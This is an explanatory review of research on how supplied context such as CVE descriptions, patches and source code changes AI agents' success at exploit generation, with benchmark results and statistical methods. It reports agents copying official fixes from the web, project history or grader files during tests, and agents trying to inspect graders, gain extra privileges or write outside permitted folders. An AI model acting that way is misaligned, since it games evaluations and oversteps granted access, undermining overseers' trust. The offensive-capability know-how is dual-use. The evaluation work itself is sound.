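# How supplied context such as code or documentation changes AI exploit generation

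## What exploit generation is and what context can supply

Exploit generation means creating an input or a program that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Defenders do it to judge how serious a flaw is and to test repairs, and attackers do it to break in. Until recently it required a specialist, who often needed days or weeks. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write prose and code on request, can now do part of the work. How often they succeed depends partly on the supplied context, which is anything about the target or its flaw that the AI system receives beyond the instruction to attack it. Examples include a description of the flaw, the program's source code, the repair, a crash report, or a manual.

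### Flaws, repairs and exploits

Suppose a program that prints name badges reads a visitor's name from a file and copies it into a space in memory that holds twenty letters. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, so a thirty-letter name spills into the adjacent memory, where the program stores what to do next.

The badge program's missing check is a vulnerability by either of two definitions. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines the term broadly as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The causes can be configuration or design choices as well as coding mistakes. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it more narrowly as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited.

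Once someone reports the flaw, it may get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, each entry has an identifying number, a brief description and references to reports or advisories. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the catalogue had over 337,000 entries in March 2026, with about 248 new reports a day. For the badge program, the description might be a single line, such as "Long names in badge files can corrupt memory."

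The patch is the change that fixes the flaw. In this example, it is one new line that rejects any name over twenty letters. If the program is open source, anyone can read that line. Otherwise, users receive only an updated binary, the compiled form of the program, which lacks the variable names and comments that make source code readable.

A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that shows that the vulnerability can be triggered. One example is a badge file with a thirty-letter name. The letters overwrite the note, and the program crashes when it tries to follow the resulting gibberish. That is enough for someone who only wants to stop badges from printing. A working exploit goes further and uses the flaw to reach an attacker's goal, such as reading a protected file. The attacker has to know which of the spilled letters land on the note, replace the note with something the program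 will follow, and get past defences such as the random rearrangement of memory each time the program starts.

Triggering a crash is far from completing an exploit. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CYBERBINGYM*, gave AI agents 100 real vulnerabilities in compiled form and scored the two outcomes separately. To pass the differential crash test, an agent had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. To complete an exploit, it had to retrieve a secret from a running copy of the program. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 passed the crash test on 88% of the tasks and completed an exploit on 20%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 had a similar crash rate, 85%, but completed an exploit on only 6%. Kimi K3 passed the crash test on 64% and completed no exploits.

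### Four steps, and which of them is hard

The attacker has to locate the flaw, reach it, trigger it and turn it into control. In the badge program, locating the flaw means finding the line that copies the name. Reaching that line may require getting other details right. If the program copies names only for visitor badges and discards any file with a malformed date, the attacker's file must be for a visitor badge and have a valid date. The twenty-first letter of the name then triggers the flaw, and the attacker has to turn the resulting spill into control of the program.

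*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades each attempt more finely, on a scale of 16 capabilities. The lowest include reaching the repaired lines and triggering the bug. Above a crash come primitives, which are repeatable abilities such as reading or writing memory at a place the attacker chooses, and the highest is control of the program. The benchmark covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and every model received a description of the flaw and the patch. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often crashed the engine, but only GPT-5.5 took control, on a single flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41. It had the same material as the other models, so what kept most of them from taking control in May 2026 was a lack of skill.

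*Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by the security firm Errata Security, puts the difficulty elsewhere. It calls reaching the vulnerable function the hardest part of exploit development, because that requires building a network packet or a file in precisely the right form. The disagreement probably comes from differences between the targets. V8 is built to run whatever script a web page contains, so an attacker's input reaches it in few steps. Input has to get through more steps to reach a flaw deep inside a file format or a web application. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) support the older view for the web in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, tracing most of their models' failures to missing "navigation context", the information on how a request gets to the flawed code.

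The last step is still difficult when the first three are done. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents an input that already triggers the flaw, a description and the source code. The best agent, running Claude Mythos Preview, produced working exploits for 157 of 898 cases (about 17%) within two hours each, and GPT-5.5 produced 120.

### What each kind of material answers

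Context helps when it supplies any of five facts that the attacker would otherwise have to work out: what kind of flaw the software has, where the flaw is, how outside input reaches it, how the software is set up, and whether the last attempt worked.

| Material | What it answers best | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability description | What kind of flaw, and in which product | The exact place and the way in |
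| Source code | How input travels through the program | Which of many thousands of lines matters |
| Patch | Where the flaw is, and often the condition that triggers it | The way in from outside, and control |
| Crash report | Whether an attempt worked, and where the program failed | The original mistake, which may lie earlier |
| Documentation and setup instructions | How the software runs and what valid input looks like | The flaw itself |

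The rows overlap, since a good advisory may name the faulty function and a manual may describe the broken feature. Material can also contain an answer without making it easy to find. The badge program's source code contains everything about the flaw, but a reader has to notice that a check is missing. The patch adds hardly any facts about the old program, but it narrows the search from the whole code to one line.

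Answering one question also does not answer the next. *AXE* (2026) describes a system that receives a suspected category of weakness and its location in a web application's source code. The system still has to find the relevant code paths, the entry points an outsider can use and the preconditions for the attack. In the badge example, it would know about the copying line but would have to discover the rule about dates.

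Wang and colleagues instead sort their material by subject, into build information (source code and the recipe for compiling it), vulnerability information (the triggering input, the description and the patch) and runtime information (the compiled program and the script that launches it, from which an agent can learn how the target runs). They can give or withhold each piece of vulnerability information separately, and by default they withhold the patch. This scheme is convenient for running experiments, but the five questions are better for explaining the results, since the same document can be decisive for one flaw and useless for another.

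None of the five questions covers how to turn a flaw into control of the program, and ordinary documents seldom explain it. An earlier exploit for the same or a similar flaw is an exception. Otherwise, the setup and the outcome of earlier attempts come closest to explaining it, because control depends on which defences are enabled and how memory is laid out while the program runs.

### A single prompt and an agent

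Supplied context means different things in two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers put all of it into a single prompt, and the model answers using only that prompt and what it learned in training. Zhao and colleagues begin this way, and Chen and colleagues also use single prompts, with six levels of context. Their lowest level is the text of the CVE description. Higher levels add the CVE number, data from the US National Vulnerability Database, security advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub and, at the top, related material stored on GitHub. A CVE number contains no technical information about the flaw, so in a single prompt it can help only a model that was trained on the entry.

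An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools to run commands and reads the results. Lee and Brumley allow theirs up to 300 turns, in which they can search the source, rebuild the engine, run it under a debugger and submit attempts to a grader that reports which capabilities each attempt reached. Such an agent can produce or find its own context. If nobody supplies a crash report for the badge program, it can feed the program a long name and read the crash. If nobody supplies a description, it may find one on the web, which is why Wijayadi and colleagues switched off web search and restricted their agents' outside traffic.

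Withholding an item therefore measures different things for a model given one prompt and for an agent. Without a crash report, the model lacks that information, while an agent may need only a few more commands to get it. A missing patch is harder to make up for, because the agent would have to work out for itself what the programmer who fixed the bug learned.

### The order in which information comes out

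Attackers and defenders do not usually get all this material at once. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw and the vendor agree on a date and publish together. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that they typically leave out critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to rebuild the attack.

Zhao and colleagues model the usual sequence with three ingredients: the description (D), the patch (P), and the full source of the files that the patch changed (F). A newly disclosed flaw comes with {D}. Within days the vendor issues a fix, and an attacker has {D, P} while many users have yet to install the fix. For open-source software the last stage is {D, P, F}. The label "full code" can mislead, since an open project's source was public all along, but outsiders did not know which files to read until the patch appeared.

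The order can also change. Errata Security recalls a period when vendors and researchers published few details, so security companies compared each patched version with the previous one to find the flaw. The makers of one intrusion-prevention system did this for the flaw that the Blaster worm exploited, because they needed to understand the flaw to write a detection rule.

Two test settings follow from the timeline. In the zero-day setting, researchers tell the system nothing about the vulnerability, and it must find the flaw itself. In the one-day setting, the vulnerability is already public or patched, and the system receives some of that information. Outside such tests, CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* discusses "zero day" as one of several terms that common usage defines ambiguously. Researchers also use "one-day" in different ways. Lee and Brumley use it for a description,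 a patch and the complete source code. Wijayadi and colleagues use it for two compiled programs, one old and one patched, with no description. Zhao and colleagues use it for a description and a patch, and call the stage with full code "N-day". Two "one-day" success rates may therefore come from quite different amounts of help.

### From program analysis to language models

The idea of using a patch as supplied context predates language models. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues stated the problem formally in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Let P be the old program, P′ the patched one and φ a safety policy, a rule that classifies what a program does as safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x such that φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe. For the badge program, any file that reaches the copying line with a name of more than twenty letters qualifies. Their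 method compares the two binaries, identifies the checks that the patch added, and derives a formula for inputs that reach a new check and fail it. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies the formula, and a run on the old program confirms it. The method produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. At the time, about 24 hours passed before 80% of the machines seen by Windows Update had checked for a patch, so they concluded that anyone who has received a patch should be assumed to have an exploit.

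Errata Security replied within the year that this was overstated, since "exploit" in the paper did not mean "working exploit" and the method automated only one of the easier steps. The complaint about the word is fair, because Brumley and colleagues count any input that violates the safety policy as an exploit. But their tests went further than that definition required. Three of the five exploits began as crashes and gave control of the program after repeated launches, another read protected files, and the fifth froze the machine. The objection is stronger when it comes to reaching the flaw. In one test the researchers recorded a browser loading a harmless page that already called the faulty routine, so they supplied part of the route themselves. And when the target was a library, which is code that other programs call, their definition accepted a set of arguments to one of its functions,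 with no file or packet from outside.

Work with language models started with writing attack code rather than analysing programs. In *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?*, Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2022) used neural machine translation, the technique behind translation software, to turn English sentences into assembly, the low-level language closest to what a processor executes. They used 3,200 annotated snippets of shellcode, the code an attacker wants the target to run once the attacker has control. Their system did not analyse any program, and the English text described the code to be written without giving any information about a target. The text therefore helped only with the last part of the fourth step. According to Chen and colleagues, later work started from descriptions of vulnerabilities and then gave models a terminal and a web browser. A 2024 experiment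 by Liguori and others examined how additional context affects the code such models write.

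## How researchers measure the effect of context

Researchers measure how much a patch or a manual helps an AI system write exploits by comparing the system's success with and without the material. The result depends on what else the system received, how many tasks it tried, what counted as success, and whether it could get the withheld material some other way.

### Adding, removing and matching

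In a cumulative design, researchers start with very little material and add one source at a time. Chen and colleagues mostly do this with their six levels, although levels 3 and 4 each supply one database and level 5 combines them. Testing five sources this way takes only six rounds, and researchers can add the sources in the order they become public.

In a removal design, researchers start with all the sources of context and take out one at a time. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) applies this to CVE-GENIE, a group of cooperating AI agents that tries to reproduce known flaws. CVE-GENIE reproduced 10 of 15 CVEs without the patch and 11 without the security advisory. A difference of one CVE is too small to show which source matters more. The condition without the advisory also left out the proof of concept, so its result may not be due to the advisory alone.

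In a matched comparison, researchers run the same tasks twice and change only one source of context. Wijayadi and colleagues did this on 20 tasks, with and without the patched program. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, did it on 112 bugs, but asked agents to repair the bugs rather than exploit them. When the prompt explained how to build and test each project, the share of repairs that stopped the crash rose from 74.1% to 77.7%. That average hid a larger gain on the 25 bugs in C and C++, from 72% to 92%. C and C++ projects compile in many different ways, while most Go and Rust projects use a standard command that an agent can guess.

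### Why the order changes the credit

Suppose researchers test a system on 100 tasks with every combination of a description and a patch. These numbers are invented:

| Material supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Description only | 30 |
| Patch only | 50 |
| Both | 55 |

A team that adds the description first will report a gain of 20 tasks from the description and 25 more from the patch, while a team that adds the patch first will report 40 from the patch and only 5 more from the description. Both results are correct for their own experiment. They differ because the description and the patch contain some of the same information, and each team attributes the gain from that shared information to whichever it adds first.

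Removing one material at a time can also misstate their combined effect. Taking the description out of the full set lowers the score by 5 tasks and taking out the patch lowers it by 25, for a total of 30, although the two together raised it by 45. The total can also be too high when materials depend on each other. If a manual and a crash report each leave the score at 10 when supplied alone but raise it to 30 together, removing either one lowers it by 20. Those two drops add up to 40 tasks, although the pair raised the score by only 20.

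One remedy is to test every combination of sources and average each source's credit over all the orders in which they could be added. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. In the table, the description would be credited with 12.5 tasks and the patch with 32.5, for a total of 45. But five sources have 32 combinations, and at the roughly $28 per task that Wijayadi and colleagues spent on their strongest agent, running 100 tasks for each combination would cost about $90,000.

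The same kind of overlap may explain a result from Le and colleagues, who gave their repair agents an input that triggers the bug. On the Go bugs, where the input was a short readable program, the share of repairs that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. On the C and C++ bugs, it stayed at 92%. Those inputs were mostly opaque files, and the bug report already included a crash trace that located the fault, so the file added little information. Such a file might still help an agent that doesn't have the trace.

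### Gains, ratios and pairs

If p₀ is the success rate without a source of context and p₁ is the rate with it, the absolute gain is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points, and the ratio is p₁ / p₀. Rises from 2% to 6% and from 60% to 64% are both gains of 4 points, but the ratios are 3 and about 1.07. The ratio makes small gains look large when the starting rate is low, and it is undefined when p₀ is zero. The gain is easier to convert into a number of affected programs. It's best to report both, along with the number of tasks.

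Neither figure shows which tasks changed, and for that researchers need a paired comparison, which matches each task's result under one condition with its result under the other. Suppose a system tries 20 tasks with and without a patch, with these invented results:

| | Solved with patch | Failed with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without patch | 5 | 1 |
| Failed without patch | 8 | 6 |

The system solved 6 tasks without the patch and 13 with it, a gain of 35 percentage points and a ratio of about 2.2. McNemar's test, which assesses whether such a difference could be due to chance, uses only the tasks whose result changed. Of these nine tasks, eight were solved only with the patch.

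If the patch made no difference, each of those nine tasks would be equally likely to favour either condition, like the toss of a fair coin. Nine tosses can fall in 2⁹ = 512 ways. In one of them every toss favours the patch, and in nine all but one do, so ten outcomes favour the patch at least as strongly as the real result. Another ten favour the other condition as strongly. The p-value is therefore 20/512, or about 0.039. In general, if b tasks improve, c tasks get worse, n = b + c and m is the smaller of b and c, then

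p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks from n, and any result above 1 counts as 1. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the patch made no difference. It is not the chance that the patch is useless.

The same totals can give different p-values, depending on how many tasks changed in each direction and whether the tasks were paired. If ten tasks had improved and three had got worse, the system would still have gone from 6 successes to 13, but p would be about 0.09. If the researchers had used two separate sets of 20 tasks, with 6 and 13 successes, the usual exact test for unpaired groups would have given a p of about 0.056. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question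 instead of comparing overall averages. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare how well models spot flaws in the same code samples when given different amounts of surrounding code.

Many papers publish only the totals, but a reader can still work out the smallest possible p-value by assuming that no task got worse. A net gain of five tasks gives a p-value of at least 2/32, or 0.0625, and a net gain of six gives at least 2/64, or about 0.03. A net gain of fewer than six tasks therefore can't reach the 5% level in this test, however large it is as a percentage. For the three extra exploits that Wijayadi and colleagues saw with the patched program, the p-value is at least 0.25. The 20-point rise that Le and colleagues report for build instructions in C and C++ is five bugs out of 25, so it also misses the 5% level. Their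 result for readable inputs in Go is much stronger evidence. The total rose from 43 to 59 of 62 bugs, and p stays below 0.001 even if as many bugs as possible got worse.

A result that misses the significance threshold doesn't show that the source had no effect. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Controlled to the Wild* that, with few runs, the experiment may have been too small to detect one. They advise reporting the size of the difference alongside the p-value. Testing many sources can also produce false positives. At the 5% level, 20 comparisons of useless materials would produce one on average. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) therefore adjusts its thresholds to account for the 28 pairs of agents it compares. It also repeats the analysis after grouping tasks whose flaws came from the same code change, because those tasks are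 not independent evidence.

### What counts as success

A differential crash test needs no human judgement because a program can run the input on both versions. Wijayadi and colleagues make theirs stricter by requiring the expected kind of memory error. They detect it with a diagnostic tool compiled into separate copies of the program, which the agent never gets. But a crash test can't measure control, and it misses flaws that don't cause a crash. Lee and Brumley found this problem in the part of V8 that translates scripts into machine code as they run. Flaws there often make V8 produce the wrong code without a memory error that a crash test could detect.

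Researchers can test for a working exploit in many kinds of software by hiding a secret, or "flag", for the agent to retrieve, but a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. Lee and Brumley point out that an agent might reach the secret through a debugging feature that real users never have. They still prefer flags for measuring how many flaws allow any code execution at all.

Their own benchmark, ExploitBench, sorts its 16 capabilities into five tiers:

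| Tier | What the agent must demonstrate | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the repaired function and lines | 2 |
| 4 | The vulnerable version fails in a way the patched one does not | 3 |
| 3 | It can find or forge objects, and read and write memory, inside V8's sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | It can discover memory addresses, and read and write memory, outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program and run code of its own choosing | 2 |

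The sandbox is an area of memory that V8 isolates to limit the damage from a flaw. To test whether an agent can read memory, the grader stores a random number there and checks whether the agent's code returns it. The grader runs such checks in three rounds, each with new random values, and gives the agent credit only if its code works in all three.

A ladder of capabilities can reveal progress that a single pass mark would miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached tier 3 on 16 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13, but GPT-5.5 reached tier 2 on two flaws and Gemini on none. Which model did better therefore depends on the tier, and also on how the results are summarised. Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts the average share of the 16 capabilities that each model reaches. This average counts reaching a line of code as much as running an attacker's program. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses the same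 ladder but also reports the share of runs that reached tier 2 or above.

Scores on the lowest tiers of this scale partly reflect the supplied context, since a model that has the patch can find the repaired lines mostly by reading it. Many of the patches also included a test that triggers a basic capability. If an experiment removed the patch, the success rate might fall sharply at tier 5, the lowest, and barely change at tier 1, the highest, so researchers need to report results for each tier separately.

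When nobody can run the output, or there is no single right answer, researchers may use an AI judge. Chen and colleagues have a model compare each exploit with a reference solution and award up to 26 points on eight criteria, without running either. Only 10 points are for targeting the right flaw and being reproducible, so an exploit that doesn't work can still earn points for documentation or safety. The score may show whether context makes exploits look more like the reference, but not whether it makes more of them work.

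AI judges are easier to justify for open-ended security tests, where an agent may report any number of flaws. Conde and colleagues use an AI judge to match the reports against a list of known flaws, and a further step credits duplicate reports only once. A real flaw missing from the list still counts as a false alarm until an expert adds it.

### One attempt or several

Language models don't give the same answer every time, and an agent that makes hundreds of choices can get a quite different result on a second attempt, so a single run can't establish its success rate. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 100 runs per model against one unchanging target. Claude Sonnet exploited a database flaw in 69 of its runs, and a smaller model, qwen2.5-coder, did so in 44.

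Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two common ways. "Any of k", usually written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. "All of k", written pass^k, is the chance that every attempt succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where consistency matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. At Claude Sonnet's 69% success rate, the same system on the same target would therefore have a pass^3 of about 33% and a pass@5 of about 99.7%.

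The choice also changes how useful context appears to be. Suppose a patch raises the chance of success on every task from 30% to 60% per attempt:

| Measure | Without patch | With patch | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 |
| All of three | 2.7% | 21.6% | 18.9 points | 8.0 |
| Any of five | 83.2% | 99.0% | 15.8 points | 1.2 |

The last row alone could make it look as if the patch hardly mattered. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which usually narrows the gaps between the three measures. A system that always solves 60% of its tasks and never solves the rest would score 60% on all three. In practice the gaps are still wide. Wijayadi and colleagues measured a success rate of 11.7% for one attempt at an exploit and 25.0% for at least one success in three attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which covers ordinary programming tasks, scores are two to three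 times as high for at least one success in three attempts as for success in all three.

Researchers can use a limited number of runs to estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, or that all of them do, by looking at every subset of that size. If an agent succeeds in two of five runs, there are ten ways to choose three of them. Nine include at least one success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 90%. None includes three successes, so the estimated chance that all three succeed is zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the general formulas and argues that papers too often rely on a single run.

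Researchers can count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which suits an attacker who can retry unnoticed, or only if all k succeed, which suits a company that wants a test it can rely on every night. Lee and Brumley use both rules. They require an exploit to work in all three rounds of grading, but they credit a model with a capability if any of its three separate runs reached it. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, the median was two successful runs out of three.

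### Contamination: context from training

A model may have read about a flaw during training, in which case it already has information that the researchers believe they withheld. This contamination doesn't appear in any list of what the model received, and it makes supplied context look less useful because the model may remember the description even when it isn't given one.

Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, tried to control for it. They took five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection used to teach software security, and made a second version of each with the same flaws but meaningless numbered names for every variable and function. Five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, tried to exploit both versions, and a second AI system prompted them to improve their exploits for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then counted the errors that would stop each exploit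 from working, using their own solutions as a guide.

Some models may have succeeded on two of the original exercises, but none succeeded on any of the five renamed ones. GPT-4o typically made only one or two errors per attempt. Dolphin Mistral, a small open model, did best on the originals but made many more mistakes after the renaming, so Jin and colleagues suspect that its training data included SEED Labs material. They also propose that models need meaningful names to understand code. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because renaming a function makes it both less familiar and less informative. Testing the models on newly written programs with meaningful names would have helped.

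The models in that experiment are also old now, and its five classroom exercises provide little evidence about real software. Some of the agents that Wijayadi and colleagues tested in 2026 completed exploits on compiled programs, so missing names are no longer enough to stop a strong agent.

Other researchers change the task so that a remembered answer no longer works. *PatchBench* (2026), another test of patching, moves old flaws into newer versions of the code and alters the surrounding code until the original repairs no longer fix them. Lee and Brumley rely on their random values, which defeat any exploit that copies an address from a published write-up. A remembered exploit that calculates its addresses afresh could still work, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. In the transcripts, they noticed models recalling general techniques, much as a human specialist would.

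### Leakage: answers within reach

An agent can also find the answer during the test. In October 2026, Le and colleagues documented three cases, all involving Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents were repairing bugs, so the cases don't show how often exploit-writing agents do the same, but any agent with similar access could find answers in the same ways.

In one case, the agent had web search. Its first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, and the last fetched the official repair. It later reported success and cited the page. In another, the researchers had left the project's full change history in the working folder, and the bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent looked that issue up in the history, found a repair that made the same change, and copied it almost line for line. In the remaining case, the agent could read a folder meant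 for the grading system. A configuration file there pointed to the correct patch, and the agent's edits matched it exactly.

The fault lies with the test, which was supposed to measure whether the agent could write a repair but instead measured whether it could find one. Le and colleagues say that a human developer would look in the change history too, so it would be unfair to call all of this cheating.

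In an experiment on exploit generation, the same leak would shrink the measured effect of a patch. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of tasks without the patch and 40% with it. If it finds the patch online in a third of the no-patch runs, its success rate across all no-patch runs rises to 20%, and the measured gain falls from 30 points to 20. In a careless experiment, a zero-day test can become a one-day test this way without anyone recording the change.

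An agent that can run commands can often download pages directly, even with its search tool switched off. Le and colleagues recommend cutting off outside network access, deleting the project's history and keeping the grader's files where the agent can't read them.

### Why evaluators read the successful runs

Even in a well-isolated test, an agent can return a correct flag without producing a real exploit. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore read the record of every such run, and they reject the run if the agent took the secret directly from the test environment or used a command feature that the target program already had. Successes are rare in these experiments, so one false success can change the result. If successes rose from two to five in a 20-task comparison but one of the five was a shortcut, the corrected rise would be from two to four, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 2.

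Lee and Brumley automatically audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address. These might have worked once, but they failed when the grader rearranged memory, and none earned credit. They also found 19 attempts by agents to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, and two to write files outside the permitted folder. The test environment blocked all 21 attempts.

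Researchers also need to check whether failures come from the test set-up. Le and colleagues found that Claude Code was making a hidden safety check before each command, and in their set-up every check hung for about two minutes. The delays were worst for large projects, which need many commands. Separately, agents wrote tests into files that the grader later tried to change, and the grader marked correct repairs as failures. These conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. If one kind of context leads agents to run more commands or write more tests, errors like these could make useful context look harmful.

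## Vulnerability descriptions and advisories

The best-known measurement of how much a vulnerability description helps comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024), which tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 real flaws, most of them in web applications. The agent exploited 87% of them when given the CVE description and 7% without it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so neither rate is much of a guide to current agents, but no later experiment has found such a large effect from a few sentences of text.

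The agent was a simple program of 91 lines that connected GPT-4 to a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and a search engine. Fang and colleagues let it try each flaw five times, checked the results by hand, and counted a flaw as solved if any attempt worked. By that measure, the percentages represent 13 flaws solved with the description and one without it. With the description, the success rate on a single attempt was 40%. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test gives p below 0.002 even if the one flaw solved without the description was among the two that the agent failed to solve with it.

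The description also made exploits much cheaper. An average run cost $3.52, or $8.80 per exploit at a 40% success rate. Without the description, all the successes were on one flaw, so at most five of the 75 runs worked. At the same price per run, each exploit would have cost at least about $53.

Even with a description, GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the 15 flaws, apparently because they were much worse than GPT-4 at using the tools. GPT-4 failed on two flaws when given the description. In one case, it couldn't operate the website's menus. In the other, the detailed description was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with English instructions.

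### More than the flaw's identity

The description seems to help an agent exploit a flaw, not just identify it. When Fang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five. At its 87% success rate with the description, it would have exploited about four.

One possible reason is that many descriptions name the faulty page or function, the affected versions and what an attacker can gain, as well as the type of flaw. An agent that only suspects that visitors can plant scripts in a site's pages still has to find the form that allows it.

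A description also removes doubt about which kind of attack to try. Without one, GPT-4 would list several kinds, pick one with no way of knowing whether it was right, and try variations of it without going back to the others. The agent could also search the web, so the product name and type of flaw in the description may have led it to published write-ups. The experiment can't separate the effect of the description itself from the effect of any write-ups the agent found.

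The comparison of one exploit with four is weaker than it looks, though. Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as identified if the agent worked it out in any of five attempts. If the agent identified each flaw in only one attempt, it had only one chance to exploit each, and its results should be compared with the 40% success rate for single attempts. At that rate, it would be expected to exploit two of the five flaws, and would exploit one or none about a third of the time by chance. The description probably did supply more than the flaw's identity, but five flaws are too few to establish this.

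Memory doesn't explain the result. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those 11 with the description. (Fang and colleagues also report that it identified 55.6% of the newer flaws unaided. That figure matches five out of nine and no whole number out of 11, so it is unclear which flaws they counted.)

The agent also didn't search for longer without the description. It took 21.3 actions on average, compared with 24.3 when it had the description. Fang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's context window filled up. Newer agents can continue for much longer. In tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex called its model an average of 286 times per task. An agent that can investigate ten possibilities in turn needs a description less than one that stops after the first.

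### What the agents in CVE-Bench were told

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) compared the zero-day and one-day settings on 40 critical-rated flaws in web applications, published in May and June 2024. It tested three agents, each running GPT-4o, and allowed five attempts per flaw. The highest success rate was 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the one-day rate, but its results and conclusion both match the figures reported here.

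The zero-day agents received the address of the application, the user names they might need, and a list of eight outcomes that would count as success, such as making the site unresponsive, reading a secret table in its database or logging in as the administrator. If the application had no ordinary web page, they also received a short explanation of how to use it. The one-day agents received the same information plus the description of the flaw from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), but nothing else about the flaw.

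Those descriptions varied widely in detail. The one for a WordPress plugin that runs online courses gives the affected versions and identifies the flaw as missing permission checks in several unnamed functions. The one for a data-viewing tool called D-Tale identifies both the faulty setting and the web address where a restriction fails. The results count both as "one-day", although an agent with the first description knows what kind of flaw to look for, while an agent with the second also knows where it is and roughly how to reach it.

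The instructions changed along with the context. Zero-day agents had to find and exploit any vulnerability in the site, while one-day agents had to exploit the one described. The grader accepted any of the eight outcomes, reached by any route, so the zero-day agents had a wider choice of targets. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without the description, so the wider choice seems to have mattered more for it. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and saw that it sometimes found a flaw that was easier to exploit than the one in the CVE entry. In a payroll program, for example, it got in through the login form, although the CVE entry described a different page.

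AutoGPT did worse with a description than without one, and no agent exceeded 13% without one, so AutoGPT can't have produced the 25%. The third agent did much worse than the other two, so the 25% must have come from T-Agent, a team in which supervisors pass work to specialists. T-Agent therefore gained at least 12 percentage points, or five flaws, with the description. Its database specialist had a tool that finds database flaws automatically. Attacks that read the database made up 68% of the team's successes in the zero-day setting but only 30% in the one-day setting. The tool could find that kind of flaw without a description, so the description probably helped more with the other kinds.

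All these rates are far below the 87% that Fang and colleagues measured. The descriptions were often brief, and the agents had to explore each application before they could use the descriptions. Zhu and colleagues also stopped the agents after 30 rounds. In the 2024 experiment, five of the 15 flaws took more than 30 actions on average, and one successful attack took 100, including 70 to navigate the website. Rounds and actions may not be exactly equivalent, but a limit of this kind can stop an agent from reaching a flaw even when it knows what to attack.

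### Adding databases and advisories

A CVE description is usually the shortest text about a flaw. Chen and colleagues studied what longer texts add. All six of their context levels include the CVE description, so their experiment measures the value of the extra material but not of the description itself.

| Level | Supplied with the CVE text | What this can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | – |
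| 2 | CVE number | A cue for anything the model remembers |
| 3 | CVE number and NVD data | Category of weakness, severity score, affected versions, links |
| 4 | CVE number and GitHub advisory | Anything from a list of links to a long technical account |
| 5 | CVE number, NVD data and advisory | Both of the above |
| 6 | All of level 5 and related GitHub material | Bug reports, code changes, discussions, outside analyses |

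Seventeen models received the material on 68 CVEs. Forty-six of the flaws let an attacker run code on the target, and 22 let an attacker reach files outside the folder the software is supposed to expose. Every model did better with more context. Scores rose substantially from level 2 to level 3 and then plateaued.

Level 3 adds several facts at once, so the result doesn't show which helped. The weakness category could plausibly have helped when the CVE text was vague, and the list of versions may help a model choose the right form of attack. The links are less likely to have helped, because a model answering a single prompt can't open them.

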